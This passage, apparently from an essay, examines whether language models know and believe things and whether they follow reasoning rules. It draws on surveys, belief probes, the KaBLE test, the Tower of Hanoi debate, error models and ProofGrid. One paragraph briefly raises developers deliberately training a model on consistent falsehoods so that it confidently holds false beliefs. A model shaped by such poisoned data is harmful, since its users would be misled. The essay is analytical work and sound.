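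Williamson treats knowledge as basic, but he also thinks that nobody can know a falsehood. The version in the table drops that requirement. If a model's knowledge bank is whatever it states, a model that names Hamburg as the capital of Germany knows that Hamburg is the capital. The idea of a bank is closer to Jerry Fodor, who pictured believing something as having a sentence in a mental box. Fierro and colleagues sensibly advise against using this test, but its faults don't count against Williamson. Austin's essay is largely about what people commit themselves to when they say "I know", which he compared to making a promise.

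### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Some respondents in each group were undecided, found the question unclear or gave another answer.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
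| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The survey was small, and its respondents volunteered through mailing lists and personal contacts. The 11% is about six philosophers. The respondents were also judging the models of 2024, although their answers about what is possible in theory should depend less on the date.

The two groups also disagreed about whether knowledge is just true belief, which about half of the computer scientists accepted and about half of the philosophers rejected. This might explain part of their disagreement about models, because true belief is a lower standard than more demanding definitions of knowledge. But the computer scientists also said that they understood language models better, and the philosophers that they understood epistemology better, so either group could have been more confident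 for other reasons. The definition in terms of intellectual virtue was popular with both groups (62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists), but nobody has a good test for it. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know, though some of the others may have been thinking of animals rather than AI systems.

### Does a model believe anything?

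Four of the five tests mention belief, and Williamson also thinks that knowing something requires believing it. If models have no beliefs, they know nothing, however good their answers are.

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) draw this conclusion in *The Epistemological AI Turn*. They define belief as a mental state of taking something to be true, and they hold that machines have no mental states. They consider it a category mistake to call a model's output knowledge, so they introduce the word "knowledgeS" for the organised text that models produce. But people who think that models have beliefs will deny that machines have no mental states, so the claim needs an argument. Their main argument is that models learn statistical associations between words, which comes close to the redescription fallacy. They acknowledge that reliabilism could allow for knowledge in machines, but they confine their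 argument to justified true belief.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from a chatbot's observable behavior, such as answering questions and making suggestions. Someone who answers a question normally knows the answer, and someone who knows it believes it, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that chatbots have knowledge and beliefs, along with desires and intentions. They think mistakes don't count against this, since people make mistakes too. The weak point is the step from answering to knowing. A railway app answers the question of when the next train leaves, and Blockhead, the imaginary machine with a stored reply for every conversation, would answer almost anything. Cappelen and Dever can say that these answer only in a loose sense. But then they need a way to tell that a chatbot answers in the full sense, and it is hard to see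 how they could do that without looking at how it works.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They ask whether language models meet the conditions set by existing theories of the mind, and they find strong evidence that models represent the world. One of their main examples is a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, so the network had learned something about the board from the moves.

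Goldstein and Levinstein think a model must do more than represent the world to have beliefs. Beliefs also help explain what someone does, so the model would need fairly stable tendencies to act that are best explained by its having goals. They think the way models play games suggests such tendencies but doesn't settle the matter. The question is difficult because a chatbot will argue for either side of a debate if you ask it to, and you can't tell from its arguments alone which side it believes. David Chalmers has suggested the term "quasi-belief" for people who want to discuss these states without first deciding whether they are real beliefs.

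### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Economists and decision theorists infer what people believe from the choices they make. For example, if someone can choose between getting a dollar if it rains tomorrow and getting a dollar if it snows, their choice shows which they think is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar and may have no preference for money, but researchers can read and change every number inside it, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the network, in the form of an internal mark that distinguishes what the model treats as true from what it treats as false. They set four requirements for calling such a mark belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

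One is accuracy, meaning that the mark should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to be right. Someone trying to understand speakers of an unknown language starts by assuming that they know whether it is raining, not that they are right about monetary policy. In the same way, a researcher should test a model on the capital of France before asking it about free will.

The mark should also be coherent. If it labels "platypuses are mammals" as true, it should label "platypuses are not mammals" as false, and it should give the same label to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Unlike accuracy, coherence can be tested without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

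Uniformity means that the same mark works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. This requirement is partly for the researchers' benefit. If each subject had its own mark, they could read the model's beliefs only on subjects whose mark they had already found, usually by using questions they knew the answers to.

Finally, the model has to use the mark. Suppose a researcher finds the activity that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and switches it to false. If the model then advises someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the mark. This kind of test, in which a researcher changes a model's internal activity to see whether its output changes, is a causal intervention. A probe can't replace it, because a network can contain information it never uses.

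Early attempts to find such a mark did badly. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes were very accurate on their data. But Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models*, noticed that the data had no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

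So the probes had not learned to detect truth. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that researchers can only train a probe on statements everyone agrees about, and that truth in those statements correlates with many other properties, such as being easy to check online or being widely accepted. A probe may detect any of these instead. Requiring coherence alone doesn't solve the problem. Collin Burns and colleagues had looked for a feature that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation, but many features do that, including "true according to the Sherlock Holmes stories".

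Later results are more encouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to truth, then altered the activity along it to see whether this disrupted the model's true-or-false judgements. But they found that the direction could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which counts against uniformity. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately well on coherence, and changing their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects.

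Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. On that view, these results are decent evidence that large models have beliefs. The results won't persuade anyone who, like Krzanowski and Lipińska, thinks belief requires a kind of mind that machines lack.

### How confident, and how stable?

The platypus tests require a model to be confident of a statement, and it isn't obvious how to measure that confidence. Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probabilities the model assigns to words. But a stated percentage may only reflect how people write about their confidence. The spread of repeated answers depends partly on how randomly the software picks words, and the probability of a word depends on phrasing as well as facts, since the same answer can be written in several ways. In a paper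 on attributing confidence to language models, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but doubt that current methods measure them. The figures researchers report could therefore be mostly wrong even if models do have degrees of confidence.

A model can also be equally confident of two things but more easily lose its confidence in one of them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. To measure this, they take a belief P and pair it with every other statement x that the model doesn't reject. The stability of P is then:

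stability(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) is above t) ÷ (number of statements x)

Here t is a threshold for belief, which they set at the lowest probability of truth among the statements the model believes. If there are ten other statements and P stays above the threshold with eight of them, its stability is 0.8. They estimate the probabilities by giving the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and reading its internal activity with a probe whose options are true, false and neither. "Neither" covers cases such as the location of Norminsk, a city that doesn't exist.

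Dies and colleagues tested twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. How strongly a model supported a statement predicted, on its own, less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across different models. Bigger models weren't consistently more stable.

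These scores are hard to interpret. Most facts about cities are unrelated. If you learn that Surat is in India, you should be just as sure as before that Oslo is in Norway, so a perfect reasoner would score close to 1 on most of these beliefs. A score of 0.71 might mean that irrelevant statements affect the models' beliefs, which would be a serious defect in a system that is supposed to know about medicines. But some of the shortfall may come from the method, because any probability that the probe assigns to "neither" counts against the belief. A second way of estimating the probabilities ranked the beliefs similarly but gave scores much closer to 1, and Dies and colleagues recommend relying on the rankings more than on the scores themselves.

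The researchers also tested whether stability is related to how models behave. They matched pairs of beliefs that a model supported about equally but that differed in stability, then challenged the model three times, as a user who disagreed might. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. But the differences were usually small, and the researchers could be reasonably sure of a difference in that direction in only 11 of the 36.

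In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares true opinions to statues that run away unless somebody ties them down, and says we tie them down by working out why they are true. The kind of stability that Dies and colleagues measure is a sign that something ties a belief down, but that something needn't be a reason. As they point out, a model that kept a false belief against all the evidence would score very well.

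Because of these difficulties, some people would rather have a new concept than stretch the old one. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a concept of knowledge made for language models, and "knowledgeS" is another attempt to give models their own category. A new concept lets people describe what models can do without claiming that they are like us. But we mostly ask whether someone is knowledgeable because we want to know whether to rely on what they tell us. A new concept would have to help with that too, so the same questions about reliability and reasons would come up again.

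### Learning about platypuses from other people

If a model does believe that platypuses are mammals, is its belief justified? It has never seen a platypus, but neither have most people who know this. They read it somewhere or a teacher told them. Philosophers call this testimony, and they disagree about how it justifies a belief. David Hume thought that you need an independent reason to trust the people who tell you things, such as their record of being right. Thomas Reid thought that you may take people at their word unless you have a reason to doubt them.

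A model's training text is full of testimony, much of it from people who knew their subject. The network retains some of what they wrote but usually not who wrote it, much as people remember facts after forgetting where they learned them. But a pupil understands that her teacher is telling her something and can decide whether to accept it, whereas a model's training has no separate step at which the model accepts what a writer says. The same procedure adjusts its weights whether the text comes from a zoology textbook, a novel or a joke. Someone could reply that children also learn a great deal without noticing who said it, and that a model may learn indirectly which kinds of writing to rely on. Researchers could look for signs of such learning inside the network, much as Fierro and colleagues suggest for the virtue test.

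A reliabilist asks how often the whole process, from the writers to the model's answer, leads to true beliefs, and so doesn't need to settle whether training is a case of being told things. For basic facts about well-known animals, the process is probably very reliable, so a reliabilist can count the platypus belief as justified. Popular myths are a harder test, because a model that repeated what people write most often would get many of them wrong. When a user mentioned the belief that hair grows faster after you cut it, OpenAI's GPT-4o pointed out that many people think so but that cutting has no effect. This is only one example, though, and corrections of that myth are easy to find in print.

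An internalist would say that the model needs reasons it can access. Llama could write that platypuses have fur and produce milk. An internalist could accept its belief as justified if being able to write out a reason counts as access and if Llama's answer rests on those reasons, but both conditions are doubtful. An internalist who follows Hume would also want the model to have grounds for trusting its sources. You can probably say that you learned about platypuses at school and that schools are mostly right about animals. A model can write that its training text included a lot of zoology, but it may have learned to write that from articles about language models rather than from any record of its own training.

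The two views differ most clearly when a model's training text is false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that developers could act like Descartes' demon, who deceives a person about everything, by choosing training text that gives a model terrible beliefs. If developers replaced all the zoology in that text with consistent falsehoods, the model might confidently explain why platypuses are fish. It wouldn't know that they are fish, because that is false. A simple reliabilist would also call its beliefs unjustified because they come from an unreliable process. Many internalists would say that it is just as justified as an honestly trained model, if either is, because it has equally good reasons from its own point of view.

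### Can models tell belief from knowledge?

Some internalists expect a person who knows something to be able to reflect on it as knowledge, which requires understanding how knowledge differs from belief. Unlike a belief, knowledge has to be true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models respect this difference. They collected 500 true statements from ten fields, wrote a slightly altered, false version of each, and turned all 1,000 statements into 13,000 questions. They gave this test, named KaBLE, to fifteen models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

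In one question, a user states the belief that "octothorpe" is another name for the % symbol, and then asks, "Do I believe that the word 'octothorpe' is another name for the % symbol?" The right answer is yes, because the user has just said so. GPT-4o answered no, explaining that an octothorpe is the # symbol. The models confirmed the user's stated belief 92.1% of the time when it was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the question attributed a false belief to somebody else, they answered correctly 80.7% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues also found that the models lacked a firm grasp of the requirement that knowledge be true, and had particular trouble with nested cases such as whether James knows that Mary knows something.

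GPT-4o also refused to confirm one true belief. A user said they believed that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, then asked whether they believed it. The model answered no, on the grounds that the two had not won. Its information was out of date, but even correct information about the prize would have been irrelevant to what the user believed.

KaBLE tests whether models understand claims about belief and knowledge. A model could fail this test and still know things, just as a dog can know where its bone is without any idea what knowledge is. That understanding matters for an internalist who requires reflection, but not for a reliabilist.

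It may not measure even that very well. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the octothorpe type of question with ten open models and also tried seventeen other expressions in place of "believe". With "believe", the models did 28 percentage points better on true statements than on false ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better on false statements. The five largest models were fairly accurate on false statements when users said they were up to 80% confident, but their accuracy fell by between 18 and 48 points when users said they were 100% confident.

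Nguyen and Salim think that when the models are asked whether the user believes something, they check whether it is true instead. In a sample of the models' chains of thought, 43% were mainly concerned with checking the facts. When the statement was false, these chains led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. This gap might only reflect which questions prompt fact-checking, so the researchers also changed the instructions. For "believe" and three similar expressions, telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, while telling them to check lowered it to 37%. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the network's attention to the false statement also raised accuracy, from 59% to 71%, and hardly affected the model's ability to judge whether statements were true.

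This is good evidence that the original scores underestimated what models can do. A model that can answer correctly after one extra instruction must have some ability to separate what a user believes from what is true, even if it doesn't use that ability by default. But the right answer to every question of this type is yes, so an instruction that only made the models more likely to agree with the user would also have raised their scores. The researchers changed the order of the options to check that the models weren't just choosing the first one, but that doesn't rule out a preference for the word "yes". Nguyen and Salim suggest that future tests include questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which a model that had only become more agreeable would get wrong.

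## Puzzles made longer or reworded: is a rule being followed?

Nguyen and Salim found that replacing "believe" with "vaguely remember" changed how models answered otherwise identical questions, so the models were probably not applying one rule to all of them. This suggests a more general test, since a system that applies a rule should still succeed after changes that don't affect the rule, such as a longer problem or a different subject. For example, a child can add twenty-digit numbers, apart from occasional slips, after learning to add column by column, but not after only memorising sums.

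Networks sometimes pass tests of this kind. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer word "cabinet". Millière and Buckner cite an experiment with models whose training text always had the subject right next to the verb. The models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the subject from the verb, so they had learned more than which pairs of words go together.

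### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient puzzle for this test because one short rule solves it at every size. It has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks:

1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg.
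2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the player applies the rule again to each of them, and so on down to a single disk. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(1) = 1 and M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023, but the same rule solves both puzzles.

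In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study that used this puzzle and three others: swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. The study tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and compared some of them with versions that answer without a chain of thought. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek, and a program checked every move. The models could not run code.

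On small puzzles, the versions without a chain of thought did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. A model also wrote less before answering as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it had plenty of tokens left.

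Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* drew the sceptical conclusion, pointing out that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the Tower of Hanoi. It also reports that Claude solved seven disks less than 80% of the time and eight almost never. This drop is too steep to come from occasional slips at a steady rate. An eight-disk solution consists of two seven-disk solutions and one extra move, so a model that got seven disks right 80% of the time should get eight right about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

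Two other results are also hard to explain by length. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. It was nearly perfect on the 31 moves for five disks but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river crossings with more pairs are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, success depended on how familiar the puzzle was as well as on the rule.

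### Room to write, impossible puzzles and tools

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes, but one of its objections was correct. The river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve an impossible puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but they point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved.

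Lawsen also objected that the models had too few tokens to write out their solutions. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens cover at most twelve or thirteen disks. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. As Lawsen acknowledged, the token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Lawsen suggested that models cut their answers short by choice, and cited one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

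The blogger thezvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes someone who repeated the test with Apple's exact instructions. Above about seven disks, Claude stated the algorithm and then wrote out a solution without first working through each move. If that was typical, this change in method could explain the sudden drop.

The bar on tools raises the question of whether stating a rule is enough to show that a model can follow it. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who hands an integration exam to a computer hasn't shown that they can integrate. The two tests measure different things, because a model that writes the program has stated the rule correctly but doesn't have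 to apply it, as it would to list the moves. Carroll's Tortoise could likewise state its rule but didn't draw the conclusion.

The result in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) is less likely to come from copying a familiar program. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at a river crossing with five pairs and sometimes called this solvable puzzle "logically impossible". When it could run code, it solved a crossing with twenty pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it tested the plan in a simulation, detected the failure and found another that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tools and also began with a bad plan, but it presented the result without detecting the mistake. The tools alone therefore don't explain o4-mini's success, since the model also had to respond to what the simulation showed, although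 this was a single case.

### Small errors in long tasks

Khan and colleagues also point out that even a very careful system will usually fail at a long enough task. If each move is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of getting m moves right is p^m:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
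| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | practically 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

A model that gets 999 of every 1,000 moves right has presumably learned something very close to the rule, yet it would fail the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi about two times in three, because the puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors did not fit their data well and proposed a different explanation. At each step of a repetitive task, a network should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest, but it does this slightly imprecisely. They assume that these small errors add up as the text grows, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions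 in which an error can go. With two directions, it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here c is the length of the task. If r were 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A model's accuracy could therefore be almost perfect on short tasks and fall sharply on longer ones without any change in its method.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and asked for the first c moves with ten disks. They also gave the models a procedure. To find which disk moves at step 12, for example, one writes 12 in binary, as 1100. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as c grew, and the formula described the fall well.

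Shojaee and colleagues had also supplied the algorithm in one of their experiments, and it hadn't helped. They took this as a sign of a deeper weakness, since carrying out a known procedure should be easier than discovering one. Raju and Netrapalli conclude instead that a model given the procedure doesn't need to reason, so its failure isn't a failure of reasoning. The disagreement is partly about whether applying a given rule counts as reasoning. On the account of inference used here, it can. But a person who makes a slip in a long multiplication is still multiplying, so a model's error partway through a puzzle doesn't by itself show that it wasn't following the rule.

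A good fit to a curve with two adjustable numbers is not strong evidence about what happens inside a network. A further experiment supports the explanation more directly. Raju and Netrapalli had the smaller Gemini model label each digit with its place in the number before multiplying, which should make the right digit easier to find. With labels, it did better than the larger model did without them. But the larger model's results on ordinary addition didn't fit the formula at all until the researchers made it follow a set procedure. They suspect it had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If they are right, it was not following one rule for addition, even though it could follow one when told to.

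### What is known about newer models

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, calls the results of Apple's study "wrong" and attributes them to a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

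As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on those models. The closest study is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi. The newest were GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which both came out before GPT-5.5. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than half.

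Utsho and colleagues expected a system that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and one that relies on rough patterns to fail abruptly. This is a poor test for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Even a system that follows the rule but slips once in a thousand moves would go from solving 77% of puzzles with eight disks to 2% with twelve. The test is more reasonable for puzzles whose solutions grow slowly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives an example from small networks trained on Apple's four puzzles. The best network solved 84% of block puzzles with eight or nine blocks and 75% of those with ten, all larger than the puzzles it had trained on. But no network solved any Tower of Hanoi puzzle outside the training range, and the best solved only 11% within it. The same kind of network can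 therefore learn something general about one puzzle and almost nothing about another.

There is some direct evidence that models can now carry out long exact procedures. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a file into a short code, and one wrong bit during the calculation spoils the result. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a full run that took 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier ones. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers repeated the basic operations and used the answers that agreed. The run is longer than a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, though a model that works through tools has an easier task than one that must write out every move unaided.

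Bubeck works for the company whose models he is defending, but his claim is plausible. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the unit distance problem, in one attempt. It would be surprising if its successors lost track after 40 mechanical moves, although skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee accuracy in keeping track of steps.

Even if Bubeck is right, a longer run of correct moves doesn't settle whether the models follow the rule. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that newer models can follow more steps, but that most of the time they probably haven't learned the algorithm. He thinks they piece together parts of the many worked examples they have seen. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to test the models on puzzles well beyond the lengths and kinds in their training data, which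 is difficult when developers don't publish that data.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a particular task, from competence, the underlying ability the task is supposed to measure. Someone who knows how to multiply may get a problem wrong because they are tired, or someone may copy the right answer without knowing how to multiply. Performance is therefore evidence of competence, but other information can outweigh it.

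High scores can mislead if a model has seen the questions before. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, although people did better in 2025. One explanation is that the 2024 questions were in the models' training data. Altered questions can reveal the same problem. Millière and Buckner report that models which solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model that answers "they weigh the same" when there are two kilograms of feathers has recognised the riddle without comparing the weights.

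But a low score can be just as misleading. In some experiments, networks trained on simple sentences failed almost completely on sentences with more deeply nested phrases, so they seemed unable to apply grammatical rules to new structures. Later work traced much of the failure to the notation used for the sentences' meanings. After researchers rewrote the training data without changing those meanings, the same kind of network did much better. The impossible river crossings are a more obvious case of blaming a model for a fault in the test.

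Attributing a failure to performance requires evidence, though. Anyone who says that a model has the rule but something always gets in the way should be able to name the obstacle and show that the model does better without it. The multiplication experiment does this for noise, but nobody has done it for Claude's failure after four moves of a river crossing.

### Right answers from shortcuts

A model can also do well on new questions without using the rule they were meant to test. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, including Melanie Mitchell, studied models on visual puzzles carefully designed to test general reasoning, in which the solver has to find the pattern behind some examples and apply it to a new case. Quanta Magazine reports that the models did extremely well, but partly by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Counting only right answers doesn't show whether a model used general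 reasoning or a shortcut that happened to work.

Some shortcuts are reliable. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give the example of colouring the points of a network with two colours so that no two connected points match. Someone who spots a loop with an odd number of points can say at once that no such colouring exists, because a theorem guarantees this for every network. A shortcut based on an irrelevant surface feature works only while that feature goes along with the right answer, so it is likely to fail when the feature changes. A reliabilist would therefore trust answers based on the theorem across a much wider range of problems than answers based on the surface feature, even if both were right on every test question.

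### When the conclusion is believable

Another way to test whether a rule is being followed is to change what an argument is about. The argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, as replacing "roses" with "dogs" shows, but many people accept it because the conclusion is true. Psychologists call this a content effect.

Another example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people get this wrong. The logic is the same when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, but people do much better. They then check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

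Millière and Buckner describe work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found the same pattern in language models. The models judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions, and they made mistakes when validity and believability conflicted. They also tended to be less confident about problems that people took longer to solve.

This is evidence against the idea that the models apply a purely formal rule, since such a rule would give the same verdict about roses and dogs. If it were also evidence that the models can't reason, it would be evidence that people can't either. In Shea's terms, associations tied to a particular subject can help or hinder a person's general procedures. It is difficult to tell from the models' answers alone whether they also have a general procedure.

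### Looking for the rule inside the network

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a network that researchers trained on short programs such as:

a = 5
b = a
c = b

Finding the value of c requires following the chain back to 5. Millière and Buckner describe how the network studied by Yiwei Wu and colleagues began with shallow tricks and later developed a general method. Parts of the network passed information from one position in the text to another by storing it in the network's internal activity and retrieving it later, somewhat as a computer uses memory. The method depended on the structure of the program but not on which letters or numbers it contained. Wu and colleagues confirmed this with causal interventions, so their evidence was not limited to the network's correct answers.

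That is strong evidence that such a network can learn a rule that works for any content. Following such a rule comes close to a bare inferential transition, the kind of built-in logical step that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, but it's an open question whether the network's representations are sentence-like enough to qualify. The network learned from programs alone, though. A chatbot learns from ordinary text, where remembering facts and guessing from context often help, so it might never develop such a method or might not rely on it.

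A causal intervention can show that a model uses certain information without showing that it arrived at the information by a general rule. When researchers changed the internal record of a square in the network that learned the board game Othello, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the record. But other researchers found that it worked out the board with many small, local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent procedure.

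The most relevant result for language models trained on text concerns syllogisms, two-premise arguments like the one about roses. According to Millière and Buckner, Kim and colleagues found a circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular task) that handled syllogisms the same way whatever they were about. But knowledge stored elsewhere in the model could override the circuit, especially when the logical conclusion conflicted with that knowledge.

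This would explain the content effects, and it fits the distinction between competence and performance well. The model has a general procedure, and the researchers have identified what interferes with it. It also means that the model could have the rule and still give a wrong answer about roses, or could give a right answer about an argument with a believable conclusion without using the rule.

### Does a model stand by its own proofs?

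If stored knowledge interferes with a rule, we can test for the rule by removing anything the model could know about. Arkoudas and Batzoglou do this with ProofGrid, a set of fifteen tasks in which most statements are just letters. From "p or q" and "not p", for example, a model may conclude q, whatever p and q stand for. Models write proofs, check them, and fill in missing parts, using a notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A program checks the proofs step by step.

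Arkoudas and Batzoglou left out the Tower of Hanoi because its long solutions mostly test bookkeeping. Their proofs take up a few pages at most, so models don't run out of space to write them. There is no standard method for writing such proofs, so a model can't write one by following a familiar algorithm.

They tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards, and the results differed far more than scores on ordinary mathematics tests:

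| Model | MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems | A basic ProofGrid proof-writing task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

Gemini's 94% is good evidence that a model can apply logical rules without help from the subject matter. The low scores of the other two suggest that much of their success in ordinary mathematics depended on something else, perhaps familiarity with the types of problem. But a model can also fail ProofGrid despite a good grasp of the argument. The checker, which ignores small slips in notation and looks for the first real mistake, showed that leading models often planned a proof well but got individual steps wrong. Every model in the study failed the hardest tasks.

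The most interesting result is that models often rejected wrong steps from their own proofs when asked about those steps separately. For example, a model may go from "p or q" straight to p in a proof, but correctly say no when asked whether p follows from "p or q". Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability, and their Epistemic Stability Index measures how well a model's proofs agree with its separate judgements about what follows from what. Even the best models were highly unstable, including on tasks where they scored well.

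This could be another gap between competence and performance. The model may recognise the rule but lose track of it in the middle of a long proof, just as a student may miss a mistake while writing their homework and notice it the next day. That reading would be more convincing if the mistakes became rarer in shorter proofs. Writing a proof and judging a single step may also depend on different processes in the network, with only the second following the rule closely.

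Either way, the result bears on Boghossian's taking condition. If a model's separate answer shows that it does not take p to follow from "p or q", then taking p to follow is not why it wrote p in the proof. A defender could say that the model took p to follow at the time and changed its verdict later, as people sometimes do. But then its takings would change with the task, and they would poorly explain why its good proofs are correct.

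## Adding 36 and 59: a correct answer with a different explanation

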